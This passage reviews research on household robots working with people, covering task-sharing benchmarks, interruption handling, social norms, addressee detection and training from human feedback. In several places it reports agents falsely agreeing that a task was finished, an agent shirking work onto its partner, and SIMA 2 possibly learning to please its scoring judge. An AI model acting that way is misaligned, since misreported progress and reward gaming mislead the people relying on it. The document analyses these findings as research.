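The paper's headline result is that a person working with a model needs 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. Those ratios are for the 8B model on the validation tasks. With the 70B model, they are 1.8 and 1.4.

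If a chore takes Ana 20 steps by herself, it takes 22 with the robot, or 1.1 times as many, and would take about 15 with another person. The robot did 26% of the subtasks, so if they were all equally long, Ana did about 15 steps' worth of work and spent the other seven waiting, searching, or working around the robot. Some people would accept finishing later in exchange for doing less work, but not when they are in a hurry.

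On the test tasks, however, a person working with the 8B model took 14% fewer steps than a person alone. Chang and colleagues write that the slowdown appeared there too, but their figures show it only for the 70B model, at just 4%. They consider the test tasks harder, and perhaps a longer job leaves more for even a slow helper to do. PARTNR's results are therefore too mixed to support the general claim that robots slow people down, but people did better with a second person than with a robot in every comparison.

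### Why the robot was a poor partner

When two models worked together, 21% of their successful object moves did nothing for the task, against about 5% for one model alone. A model would repeat a job when it couldn't tell whether its partner had done it, and sometimes it undid finished work. When one model planned for both partners, the figure was only 4%, because it had both partners' plans. Two models with no way to share their intentions were slower than one.

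This explains less about the trials with people, where the wasted share was 12–13%, slightly below the 15% for two people. In those trials the robot did too little, most likely because it was slow to plan. The 8B model produced its plans 8.6 times faster than the 70B model and took on more of the work.

Ordering problems had little to do with teamwork. Pairs of models succeeded on 82% of constraint-free tasks but only 60% of temporal tasks, which require steps in a certain order, such as clearing the candles before bringing the plates. A single model showed a similar gap, at 85% and 58%.

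People also made up for the robot's mistakes. Teams of a person and a model succeeded in 91–92% of validation tasks, close to the score for people alone, because the people noticed what the robot had missed and did it themselves. The success rate alone therefore makes the robot look more capable than it was.

### Results since 2024

Newer models beat the 73% baseline on PARTNR with idealised actions and perception. Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, report 77% for OpenAI's o3-mini with separate planners, though it took 4,977 steps, about 50% more than Llama. In 2026 Szlatincsán and colleagues reached 83.6% with DeepSeek V3.2 when each agent could see what its partner was doing in the same room. Their version of the task was also harder, because the robot no longer had access to everything the simulated person saw.

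Their results are a reason for caution about goal inference. When they told agents to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own, success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The agents probably left jobs undone because they expected the partner to do them. Even when the two Llama models were given the location of every object, they predicted the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Ana's robot should treat its prediction as a guess and check it against what she does, as the inverse-planning calculation does with each new step.

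The robot in these runs usually completed more than half of the subtasks and finished before the simulated person. Only the person could wash, fill or switch things on, and those jobs tend to come last, after somebody has carried the objects to the right place, so the person worked alone at the end. A robot that tries to maximise its own share of the chores could leave Ana washing up while it stands idle.

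PARTNR originally gave the partners no way to talk, so they could not fulfill the duty to tell. After Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added messages, two agents once agreed that they had finished a task when they had not, and both stopped. Cohen and Levesque's rule releases partners from a goal once they mutually believe it is met, so they may stop too early if neither has checked.

*LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) had models review their own failures in a version of PARTNR with dialogue. In one failure, an agent kept asking its partner to put things on the table and never picked up anything itself. The models turned such failures into a few general rules, such as "Wait for partner" and "Talk when necessary", and were then trained on successful runs that followed them. Success rose by an average of 4.5% over the best earlier method. A person can edit the rules, so Ana could add one requiring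 the agent to help with the washing-up.

None of these studies paired the newer models with people, so it isn't known whether a 2026 model would now save Ana time.

### Negotiating who does what

Talk can help a person and a robot share work. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial in which 18 people shared household tasks with a physical robot, and either side could propose who should do a step. The paper's system succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 28% for a simpler language-model planner. Giving that planner perfect movements and a partner who always agreed to help raised its success rate only to 33%, so most of its failures came from how it divided the work.

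The better system also asked for more help. On one long task, it used 197 seconds of the person's effort and succeeded two times in three, while the simpler planner used 21 seconds and never succeeded. The simpler planner still scored higher overall on the paper's measure of success per second of human effort (1.19 against 0.83), which shows how easily such a measure can favor a robot that asks for little help, even when it fails.

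*Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes people among the helpers its software can assign. If a robot can't do a step safely, lacks the authority or isn't dexterous enough, the software asks a suitable person. In an office, it might ask Alice to print a file because she is standing near the printer. SharedPlans also require Alice to accept the job before the robot can count on her.

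### When a new request arrives halfway

Ana will change the plan as she cooks. Suppose the robot is carrying bowls to the dining table and will then go back to the kitchen to wash a pan. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, sort what it can do with a new request into four responses:

| Response | When it fits | What Ana might say |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse it with the current plan | The robot is going to the right place anyway | "Wipe the table too" |
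| Queue it | It belongs somewhere else and can wait | "Take the rubbish out" |
| Preempt the current job | It is urgent | "The milk's boiling over!" |
| Clarify | The action or place is unclear | "Put that away" |

A common approach is to give a language model the old plan and the new request and ask for a fresh plan. The model may then drop or reorder steps unrelated to the request. CIRRA keeps the old plan fixed and only inserts new steps. It splits the plan into stretches wherever the robot moves to another place, finds the stretch in the right place for the new step, and tries the step in every position there. A language model rejects the stretch if the steps conflict, for example if no order would let the robot both wipe the table and lay food on it. Otherwise, it picks the most sensible position.

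Each step also has a rule for when it can be interrupted. The robot can stop walking immediately, but it may have to reach a safe point before it lets go of a bowl, and some movements have to be completed.

The CHIRP benchmark tests these choices with 120 written scenes. Many come in pairs, with nearly the same request at different moments in the robot's work, so a system that ignores what the robot is doing must get one of them wrong. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, CIRRA chose the right response in 74% of scenes. Asking the model directly to pick one of the four responses scored 59%, and the best method that rewrote the plan scored 44%. One rewriting method broke earlier commitments in 84 of the 120 scenes.

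CIRRA's lead over simple prompting shrinks as models improve. With a 32B model, CIRRA scored 92% and simple prompting scored 88%. CHIRP's correct answers also follow CIRRA's own rules for when to fuse and when to queue, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a system follows those rules. When given a perfect reading of each request, CIRRA scored 100%, as expected. The scenes don't show whether Ana would have made the same choice.

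On a humanoid robot working at two tables, CIRRA interrupted the current step at the right moment in all 125 trials, while the other methods averaged at most 52%. Those methods did not account for which steps were safe to interrupt, so the result is stronger evidence for having rules about this than for the rest of CIRRA's design. The robot also needs to tell Ana which response it has chosen, because if it plans to take out the rubbish later without telling her, she may do it herself.

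### What teams of agents can and can't show

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five models on 96 household tasks, each in two forms. In one, agents could go anywhere. In the other, each agent was limited to its own rooms, so they had to hand objects over. Most models did better with a second agent, even though the two had to split a fixed budget of 60 steps, 30 each. Performance improved with team size up to a point and then declined, and teams did worse without communication.

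Success was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in runs where agents asked a teammate for a specific action, such as grabbing or placing something, than in runs where they didn't. When agents gave broad assignments, such as a room or a subtask, success was 2 points higher if they could go anywhere and 12 points lower if they had separate rooms. Success was 10 to 16 points lower when agents asked about a teammate's position or progress. These figures are correlations across runs, so they don't show that the questions did harm. Agents probably asked more when a task was going badly.

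Tests like this can run the same kitchen hundreds of times and show whether a model can split a job, pass things on and say something useful, but not whether Ana would follow the instructions, resent them or forget them. In MECoBench the agents also act in rounds, so a model that takes ten seconds to choose an action doesn't delay the others.

On PARTNR's test tasks, the 70B model succeeded more often than the fine-tuned 8B model, by 63% to 51%, when the partner was another language model. With people as partners, the two models' teams succeeded equally often, but people finished in 17% fewer steps with the smaller, faster model. A designer who chose the robot's planner from the tests between models would therefore have picked the one that people worked with more slowly.

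## Following social norms and knowing who is being addressed

Ben has come into the kitchen with Ana's four-year-old nephew, and a bread knife is lying on the counter. "Can I have the knife?" is an ordinary request from Ana, who has a loaf in front of her. If the boy asks, the robot should say no and move the knife out of his reach. With three people in the room, the robot also has to work out who is talking to it.

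### Who is asking

The same words can call for different actions depending on the speaker's age, job and relationship to the others.

| Words | Who says them | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| "It's dark in here" | Ana, chopping onions | Switch on the light |
| "It's dark in here" | An electrician who has cut the power | Bring a torch and leave the switches alone |
| "Can I have the knife?" | Ana | Pass it to her, handle first |
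| "Can I have the knife?" | Her nephew | Refuse, move it away and tell Ana |
| "What has Ana got me?" | Ben, the day before his birthday | Keep the secret without lying |

The remarks about the dark are indirect requests, because the speaker states a fact and wants someone to act on it. The others involve permission and privacy, which depend on social norms, the expectations people share about how to behave. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the norms of shared spaces into seven categories: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordinating with others, and making one's intentions clear. These often conflict. If the robot reaches across Ana for the salt, it is being helpful but crowding her.

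*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests such judgements in a simulated home, with a language model playing the residents. In one scene, a child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. The robot fails if it only refuses, because the cup is still within her reach. In another, a man has asked the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée. When she asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies.

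The right response can also depend on what someone said days ago. For example, when a resident tying their shoes says "It's raining," the robot should bring their rain jacket if they have told it that they cycle to work, but it may not need to bring anything if they have said that they drive and don't need rain gear.

### Who is taking part

Before the robot can judge a request, it has to know who is in the conversation. Sidner, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Explorations in engagement for humans and robots*, call this engagement, the process by which people start, maintain and end their connection during an interaction. Bohus and Horvitz (2009), in *Models for Multiparty Engagement in Open-World Dialog*, turned the idea into a program that tracks three things about each person nearby:

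- the person's state, which is engaged or not engaged
- the person's action, such as greeting the machine, or walking up and facing it
- the person's intention, meaning whether they would respond if the machine spoke first

Someone waiting in a queue may intend to engage without having done anything about it. Joining takes both sides, but either can end the connection alone. The program estimates a person's action at time *t* as

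P(*A*ₜ | *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ₋₁, Ψₜ),

where *S* is the person's state, *A* their action, *R* the machine's action and Ψ what the sensors pick up, such as a "Hi!" or a person turning to face the screen.

Bohus and Horvitz put the program in a kiosk with an animated face, which ran a trivia game beside an office kitchenette for 20 days. It had 121 encounters, 17 of them with a bystander watching the player. The kiosk would interrupt the game to invite the bystander to join. Bystanders answered 20 of the 23 invitations themselves and joined 8 of the 15 games in which the kiosk invited them. The player also spoke after 14 of the invitations, sometimes to encourage the bystander, although the program treated the invitation as an exchange with the bystander alone. So if the robot asks Ben a question, it shouldn't assume that Ana has left the conversation. Vision errors, such as swapping two people's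 faces, affected 7 of the 17 encounters and caused 4 of them to break down.

Distance is the simplest cue. An earlier lobby robot sorted people into four zones by distance, and often greeted them too late or greeted people who were only passing. Distance would probably help even less in a kitchen, where Ben may be standing next to the robot because the cups are there.

Bohus and Horvitz (2009), in *Learning to Predict Engagement with a Spoken Dialog System in Open-World Settings*, let the kiosk learn better cues from the people who used it. It started with a cautious rule that counted someone as engaged once a large, front-facing face appeared right in front of the camera. The rule raised only 6 false alarms among 3,274 faces. Whenever it fired, the program labelled the previous 20 seconds of that person's movements as showing an intention to engage, and labelled passers-by as having none.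 After training on 158 hours of this data, the kiosk could recognise people who were about to engage up to three or four seconds ahead, with false alarms for 2–4% of the others. The method needs no hand labelling, but a model trained this way is fitted to the place where it was trained.

### Who a remark is for

When several people are talking, the robot has to decide who made each remark and then who it is for. In *BEARING*, Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026) used a row of microphones to measure where a voice came from and marked that direction on the camera image. On 9,498 utterances from recorded group conversations, the mark raised a vision-language model's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 54% to 74%.

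The mark improved accuracy at naming the addressee by only about two points, and every method tested stayed at roughly 50–60%. When a speaker was addressing one person, a rule based on turn-taking and attention picked the right person 79% of the time. It was harder to tell whether the speaker meant one person or the whole group. For example, if Ana says "Can you take the plates through?", she may mean the robot, Ben or both. Even using hand-labelled gaze and the wording of the remark, accuracy on this question was 56–63%, where guessing would give 50%.

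Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested how much models rely on which way a speaker faces. They generated conversations between two people and an agent in a virtual room, including 320 remarks whose wording didn't show who was being addressed. In some of these, the speaker faced the listener they weren't addressing. The table shows how often each model correctly answered or stayed silent.

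| | Speaker faces the addressee | Speaker faces the other listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, not told the direction | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6, told the direction | 99.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.6, also told to trust the conversation over the direction | 91.5% | 18.3% |
| Mistral, not told the direction | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral, told the direction | 96.5% | 11.7% |

The results in the last column are less bad than they look, because the words gave no clue and a sensible person would also have followed the direction, which was the only evidence. The figures still matter because speakers often look away from the person they are talking to. In the meetings that Lobandi and colleagues studied, speakers looked at their addressee in only 45% of remarks meant for one person.

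Suppose Ana is equally likely to be talking to Ben or the robot. She looks at whoever she is addressing 45% of the time and at the other one 10% of the time (the 10% is invented). If she looks at Ben, the chance she means him is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If she looks at the pan, the chance stays at 50%, and the robot has to go by her words and who is free to help.

A third model, Nemotron 3, answered 61.9% of remarks that were plainly meant for someone else, including one that began "Fair enough, Robin". A model that scores well may still not be using the evidence of who is being addressed. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite a test on recorded three-person conversations in which GPT-4o scored 80.9%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. Adding gaze estimated from video lowered GPT-4o's score to 75.2%.

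Most of this research treats the addressee as a single label, but *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) proposes degrees of address. Degrees suit remarks such as "We're out of clean bowls", which Ana might say to Ben while hoping the robot hears.

### Knowing the norm and following it

Rezaei and colleagues tested whether models know social norms. They wrote 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips, and each question listed five things the person filming could do next. In one clip a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first, instead of stepping in or moving away. A model had to choose both the best action and the best reason for it. People got 92.4% right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 53.7%, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%.

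The way the researchers built the test probably widened that gap. Two people checked every answer, the researchers settled disagreements, and a filter removed questions that models could answer without the video. The models date from 2025 or earlier and received one frame per second, without sound.

A more basic objection is that picking the right action from a list does not show that a robot would take it. A model can tell from the list that manners are at issue, but a robot told to fetch a glass gets no such hint. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the hint. Each of its 550 simulated scenes set an ordinary goal that a planner could reach politely or rudely, for example by using the crossing or cutting across the road. The instruction didn't mention the norm, but the picture showed why it applied. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4%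 of attempts and followed the norm in 24.7%.

Compliance rose when the prompt named a broad category such as traffic rules, and rose further when it stated the rule. So the planners often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it without a reminder. A designer who relied on a question-and-answer test would miss this problem.

NormAct tests behavior more directly than a multiple-choice test does, but the planner still writes out a list of actions and nobody in the scene reacts. In LUDIUS, residents do react, across 750 scored episodes. Where possible, a program scores the results of the robot's actions, such as where the wine ended up. All the leading models did worst on the set of episodes involving several people, especially when residents' requests conflicted. Kim and colleagues added that set because models had struggled with such episodes in early tests, so low scores were likely.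 The models were generally good at remembering what residents had told them but weaker at working out what a resident believed.

The residents are still simplified. In runs with two of the leading models, 84% of the residents' responses came from a prepared list. Every episode also begins from a history in which the robot has behaved correctly, so it never has to deal with someone it offended before the episode.

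### Rules, examples or reactions

Researchers disagree about where a robot should get its norms. One option is to write them down, which lets Ana read and change them, but they are hard to word. Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 private profiles of both people in a conversation, had one person ask about the other, and then tried two rules.

| Rule in the prompt | Revealed something the person had never said aloud | Answered when the person had already said it |
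|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what a person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential, so say you don't know | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict rule protected secrets mostly by stopping the model from talking about the other person at all. With the milder rule, the model still revealed a secret in about a quarter of cases.

Another option is to rely on the norms that models absorb from text and video, adding examples where these fall short. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o look up the five most relevant cases from their collection before answering, which raised its score on new questions from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five random cases raised it only to 41.3%. Zhao and colleagues retrieved general norms from a collection of 150,000, but these helped Gemini 3 Pro less than a plain description of the relevant objects in the scene.

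The two groups also explain the failures differently. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to poor judgement about norms and under 25% to perception. Zhao and colleagues think the main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter. Both may be right about their own tests, since the list of possible actions in Rezaei's test already indicates what matters, while the bare instruction to fetch something in Zhao's does not.

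The remaining option is to learn from how people react. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* that giving a language model sensors and motors is not enough, and that a robot's perception and decisions should develop through social interaction, as a child's do. They base this argument on research about people.

*SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt, shows how hard it is for an agent to learn social skills from scratch. It lists skills that a learning agent would need among people. One is following another's gaze, a step towards joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they do. Another is role reversal. If a partner opens a door to let the agent out, the agent should be able to open the door for someone else with little or no extra training.

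Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021), in *SocialAI 0.1*, tested a simpler case. An agent had to leave a room by the correct one of four doors. It could ask two guides, one of whom lied, and a wizard who knew which guide to trust. After 28 million steps of trial and error, it succeeded 26% of the time, no better than a version that received no language, because both had learned to pick a door at random. Rewarding the agent for hearing new sentences raised success to 99.6%, but only when the researchers removed the liar. A robot built on a language model would start out knowing far more about lying and social norms.

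Learning from reactions worked for the kiosk because people either walked up to it or didn't. Reactions to bad manners are seldom so clear. When the robot comes too close, Ana may step back, or she may put up with it, in which case the robot would record her patience as approval.

### Other people's houses

Rezaei and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, although the footage covers a wide range of cultures. Their answers therefore reflect what US residents think people in those cultures should do. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary and warn against using the dataset to tell anyone how to behave.

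Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by telling the robot the rules. One set of episodes follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and tests whether the robot follows the customs it was told. This suits a household robot because Ana only has to state a rule once. But people don't think to state every rule. For example, a family may not notice that only the grandfather sits in his chair until a guest sits there.

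Rules also vary by person and place. Ben may let the boy have biscuits before dinner at his own house, while Ana does not allow it at hers. The robot needs to record who set each rule and where it holds. The models in Chen and colleagues' memory tests usually got this kind of limit wrong.

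## Training agents on human interaction

Engineers can write some of the robot's skills as rules, as Rosie's designers did, but nobody can write a rule for every way Ana might ask for a mug. The alternative is to train the robot on what people do and say. There are four main ways to do this, and many systems combine them.

| Route | What the robot learns from | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
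| Copying people | Recordings of people doing tasks together | Collecting years of recordings | A small slip puts the robot in a situation that nobody recorded |
| Learning from judgements | People's marks on its attempts | New marks whenever its behaviour changes | It avoids steps that look wrong at the time but pay off later |
| Adapting a large pretrained model | Text, images and video, then recordings of actions | Computing, and recordings of someone acting | It may talk well without ever having practised with a person |
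| Learning from the user | Ana's reactions as she uses it | Ana's patience | Early versions annoy her, and she stops asking for difficult things |

### People setting each other tasks

DeepMind worked on the first two routes in a simulated home between 2020 and 2022. Its agents are long out of date, but the papers describe in detail what this kind of training requires.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes the Playroom, a randomly arranged L-shaped room full of furniture, toys and household objects. Two people each controlled a robot figure there. One, the "setter", received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", sometimes with an extra condition such as naming objects by colour. The setter looked around, made up a request that fitted the prompt and typed it to the other, the "solver", who carried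 it out. The prompts let the researchers control how often each skill came up while setters chose the words. Setters wrote 320,144 different instructions from 24 basic prompts, in 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes.

The recordings also include vague instructions. One setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard next to the same table, and the researchers counted the episode as a success.

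In 2021 the team moved to the Playhouse, which had several rooms, and lengthened the episodes to five minutes. They collected 2.94 years of play. Solvers' messages were about a quarter as long as setters', so an agent trained to copy solvers learned from a lot of action and little conversation.

### Copying, and why small errors grow

The team trained its first agents mainly by behavioural cloning. Let *o*≤*t* be everything the solver has seen and read up to moment *t*, *a*ₜ the action the person then took, and π the probability that the agent gives to that action. Training minimises

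L = − Σₜ ln π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*).

A moment adds 0.11 to the loss if the agent gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

The agent doesn't have to act while it learns this way, so it needs no reward and breaks nothing. Once it does act, its errors can compound. If it reaches for a mug and knocks it over, it has few examples of what to do next, because people in the recordings seldom did that, and its next action is likely to be worse. The 2020 paper cites a theoretical result that if a copier errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps, its total loss of performance can grow as ε*T*², instead of the ε*T* expected if each error affected only one step. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, and ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10 instead of 0.1. The agent acted 15 times a second, so 100 steps take less than seven seconds.

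To help the agent recover, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from people's, and rewarded the agent when the network classified its behaviour as a person's. They tested the methods on the simple task of putting a named object on a bed. An agent trained only with this reward learned nothing, and one trained only with behavioural cloning seemed to put objects on the bed at random. An agent trained with both did reasonably well.

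In the full Playroom, the agents trained with this extra reward were worse at predicting what people did next in held-out recordings, but better at completing tasks. Selecting agents by how well they predicted the recordings would therefore have favored those that were worse at completing tasks.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an agent called MIA, which was trained without the second network and relied on more data. MIA also learned to judge whether a picture and an instruction came from the same episode. In live play, the human setters, who were not trying to trick the agent, judged it successful over 70% of the time. That was about 75% of the rate for human solvers, although the paper's abstract gives 75% as the agent's own success rate.

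MIA could not use words that were missing from its training, but it learned them fairly quickly. Less than 12 hours of recorded play with a drum taught it to lift drums and name their colour, and about an hour of demonstrations taught it to "clear" a table. This data was in addition to nearly three years of play.

### Turning marks into a reward

Copying had produced a fairly competent agent, so people could now give it useful feedback. Judging an untrained agent would have wasted their time. According to the 2020 paper, if an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a rater has to watch about a thousand to see one success.

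The next stage, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), began with recordings of people giving tasks to the cloned agent. In some sessions a second person watched and took control when the agent was failing, which added the examples of recovery that copying lacks. Raters then marked moments in the recordings when the solver got closer to the goal or made a mistake. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Raters were instructed to approve of relevant questions, so if the setter said to put the ball in the box and the solver asked "The white or the red one?", the question counted as progress.

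People who train chatbots often show a rater two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Two five-minute episodes in different rooms, with different requests, are much harder to compare. The team instead compared moments within one episode, using a method it called Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, after a 1952 method for working with paired comparisons. A network, the reward model, gives each moment a score *U* for how well things have gone so far. For an earlier moment with score *U*₁ and a later one with score *U*₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

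| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(*U*₂ − *U*₁) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(*U*₁ − *U*₂) |
| None | *C* × (*U*₂ − *U*₁)² |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *C* sets how strongly the score should stay level when nobody has marked anything.

These formulas come from the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text has no minus sign and subtracts the preferred moment's score from the other one. Minimising it would still push the scores in the right direction, but that loss has no lower limit and pushes hardest on pairs the model already orders correctly, so the appendix version is the better one for rebuilding the method.

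Suppose Ana asks the agent to put the blue mug on the shelf, and the reward model gives these invented scores:

| What the agent does | Rater's mark | Score *U* | Reward since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | None | 0 | None |
| Picks up the mug | Positive | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Drops it on the counter | Negative | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Puts it on the shelf | Positive | 2.0 | +1.6 |

For the first two rows, the loss is −ln σ(1.0) = 0.31. If the model had reversed their scores, the loss would be 1.31. For the drop, the loss is −ln σ(0.6) = 0.44. There are marks of both kinds between the start and the moment after the drop, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

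The agent's reward at each step is the change in score,

*r*ₜ = *U*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *U*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the episode up to step *t*. The rewards in the table add up to 2.0, the final score minus the first. The agent can't raise this total by picking the mug up and dropping it again and again, provided the score falls by as much with each drop as it rises with each pick-up.

The team also made artificial mistakes to train the reward model. In about a third of the episodes, it replaced the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode, so that the behaviour no longer matched the conversation.

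### A setter who cannot answer

The reward model could evaluate attempts without a rater, but the agent still needed someone to give it tasks. Practising with live people would have taken too long, so the researchers rebuilt the room from a recorded episode and replayed everything the human setter had typed and done, while the agent acted freely as the solver.

Suppose the recorded setter typed "bring me a mug", waited for the solver and then typed "now a plate". During replay, the agent asks, "The blue one or the white one?" The reward model may score the question highly because raters liked relevant questions, but the agent gets no answer, only the request for a plate. The agent can learn that a question sounds appropriate, but not how to use the answer or whether the question was worth the interruption. The recording may also include the setter objecting to a mistake that the original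 solver made but the agent didn't.

In a first attempt, the team replaced the replayed setter with an agent that had learned to imitate setters. Solvers trained with the imitation setter did as well with live people as those trained by replay, but worse on recorded scenes with difficult instructions. They did no worse on an easier set of scenes. An imitation setter also has to make varied, feasible requests, which is hard to teach.

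### How well the judgements worked

In live play, people rated the agent trained by both imitation and practice with the reward model successful 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 92% of the human rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent also finished sooner than the one trained only by imitation. On a simple automatic test of putting one object next to another, practice with the reward model roughly doubled the agent's success rate. The agent improved more on tasks that required movement than on answering questions.

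The team also trained agents on six kinds of simple task, worded artificially, with rewards that programmers had written. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the Standardised Test Suite, in which people judge how an agent continues from recorded situations. The paper describes the agents as struggling with people, but the evidence comes from the recorded situations, not live play. The narrow range of tasks and the artificial wording may have hurt the agents as much as the programmed rewards did.

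But programmed rewards have problems too. In the 2021 tests, a script could mark an agent wrong for calling a blue object "cyan" or "sky blue", and correcting the scoring rule for counting tasks changed the scores by up to 30%.

The researchers then repeated the cycle for one skill, building towers. They recorded 55,000 episodes with the copying agent, collected marks, retrained, and recorded 66,000 more with the improved agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people in recorded tower-building situations. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so raters need to mark new episodes as the agent improves and its behaviour changes.

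Raters also tend to judge what they can see at that moment. If the robot has to take five bowls out of the cupboard to reach Ana's soup pot, a rater may mark each removal as a mistake, and the robot may learn to leave the bowls there. The team warned that its method could produce such short-sighted agents.

### Adapting a model that can already talk

The Playhouse agents learned English from the recordings. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind instead started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of the company's general model, and trained it to play 3D video games. The agent sees the screen and produces keyboard and mouse commands, as a human player would, and can also reply in words. Its training environments included the Playhouse.

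Despite its broad knowledge of the world, Gemini performed poorly as an agent without this extra training. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. After training, SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as experienced players and succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, which had learned to read instructions from scratch.

Most of the agent's training data was human play. Some players recorded themselves and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with a setter instructing a solver, so that the instruction came before the action it caused. People rarely explain themselves while playing games, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to go with a small set of the recordings. The agent then practised tasks that a program could check, such as crafting an item.

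SIMA 2 can confirm a request, report progress and ask a clarifying question. These abilities come from Gemini's general training and from dialogue that Gemini wrote. The people in the recordings were instructing one another, and the paper describes no training in which people talked live with the agent. So the agent can phrase a good question, but it never learned from people's answers or from their impatience at being asked.

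The SIMA Team also let the agent practise without people. One Gemini model set tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers had adjusted the scoring prompt to match a small set of human preferences. In ASKA, a Viking survival game new to the agent, SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed all of them.

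The judge that produced those scores had also supplied the training reward, so the agent may partly have learned to do what the judge scored highly. A second test, in which researchers gave the agent instructions themselves after a longer run of this practice, is better evidence. The agent got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. However, a judge that works from video could detect that the mug reached the shelf but not that Ana wanted to drink from it.

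The extra training lowered SIMA 2's scores compared with the original Flash-Lite, by 15% on a mathematics test, 20% on a science test and 8% on a coding test. The team calls these losses modest, but a household robot needs general reasoning to work out what Ana means, so an engineer should check whether that has declined too.

Physical robots can also start from a general model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one version in which Gemini 2.0 controls a robot by writing code or following a few examples, with no training on robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses two models: one talks with the user, plans and checks whether each step has worked, and the other, a vision-language-action model, moves the robot. The second model was trained on thousands of tasks recorded on three kinds of robot, plus public text, images and video. The description of the data mentions no recordings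 of people working with a robot or correcting it.

The system also saves data because skills recorded on only one kind of robot partly carry over to the others. This helped most on a humanoid robot, for which recordings were scarce. A new robot therefore needs less data to learn to move, but the transfer gives it no experience of interacting with a partner.

Hi Robot filled the same gap with model-generated remarks, which are easy to produce and can cover many situations but reflect a model's predictions of what people would say. All of these systems date from 2025, and newer ones may use different data.

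### Learning from the person who gives the instructions

A robot in use works with the person it has to please. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, tested whether an agent could learn from that person in the card game CerealBar, where a person leads and the agent follows. While the agent moved, the leader could press one button to approve and another to disapprove, and could stop the agent if it was going badly wrong.

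The program first matched each press to a movement, subtracting 0.2 seconds from the time of the press to allow for the person's reaction. For example, if the follower turned left at 10.0 seconds and stepped forward at 11.0, and the leader pressed "disapprove" at 11.1, the program treated the press as if it came at 10.9 and counted it against the turn. The movement then received a reward of +1 or −1, decided by majority if there were several presses.

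About 63% of movements got feedback directly. People often wait to see where the follower is heading before responding, so the program also gave each movement without feedback the reward of the next movement that had it, if there was one within eight steps. This raised the share of movements with a reward to 82%.

After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent on all the data so far. They reduced the weight of examples that no longer matched its behaviour, multiplying each one by

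min(1, π_now / π_then),

where π_then is the probability that the old agent gave to the movement and π_now is the probability under the agent in training. If the agent is now half as likely to make a certain wrong turn, an old complaint about that turn counts half as much. Without this, the agent would keep learning from mistakes it has already given up.

They ran 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, for $15,944, or about 34 cents an instruction.

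| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Average game score | 3.3 | 5.3 |
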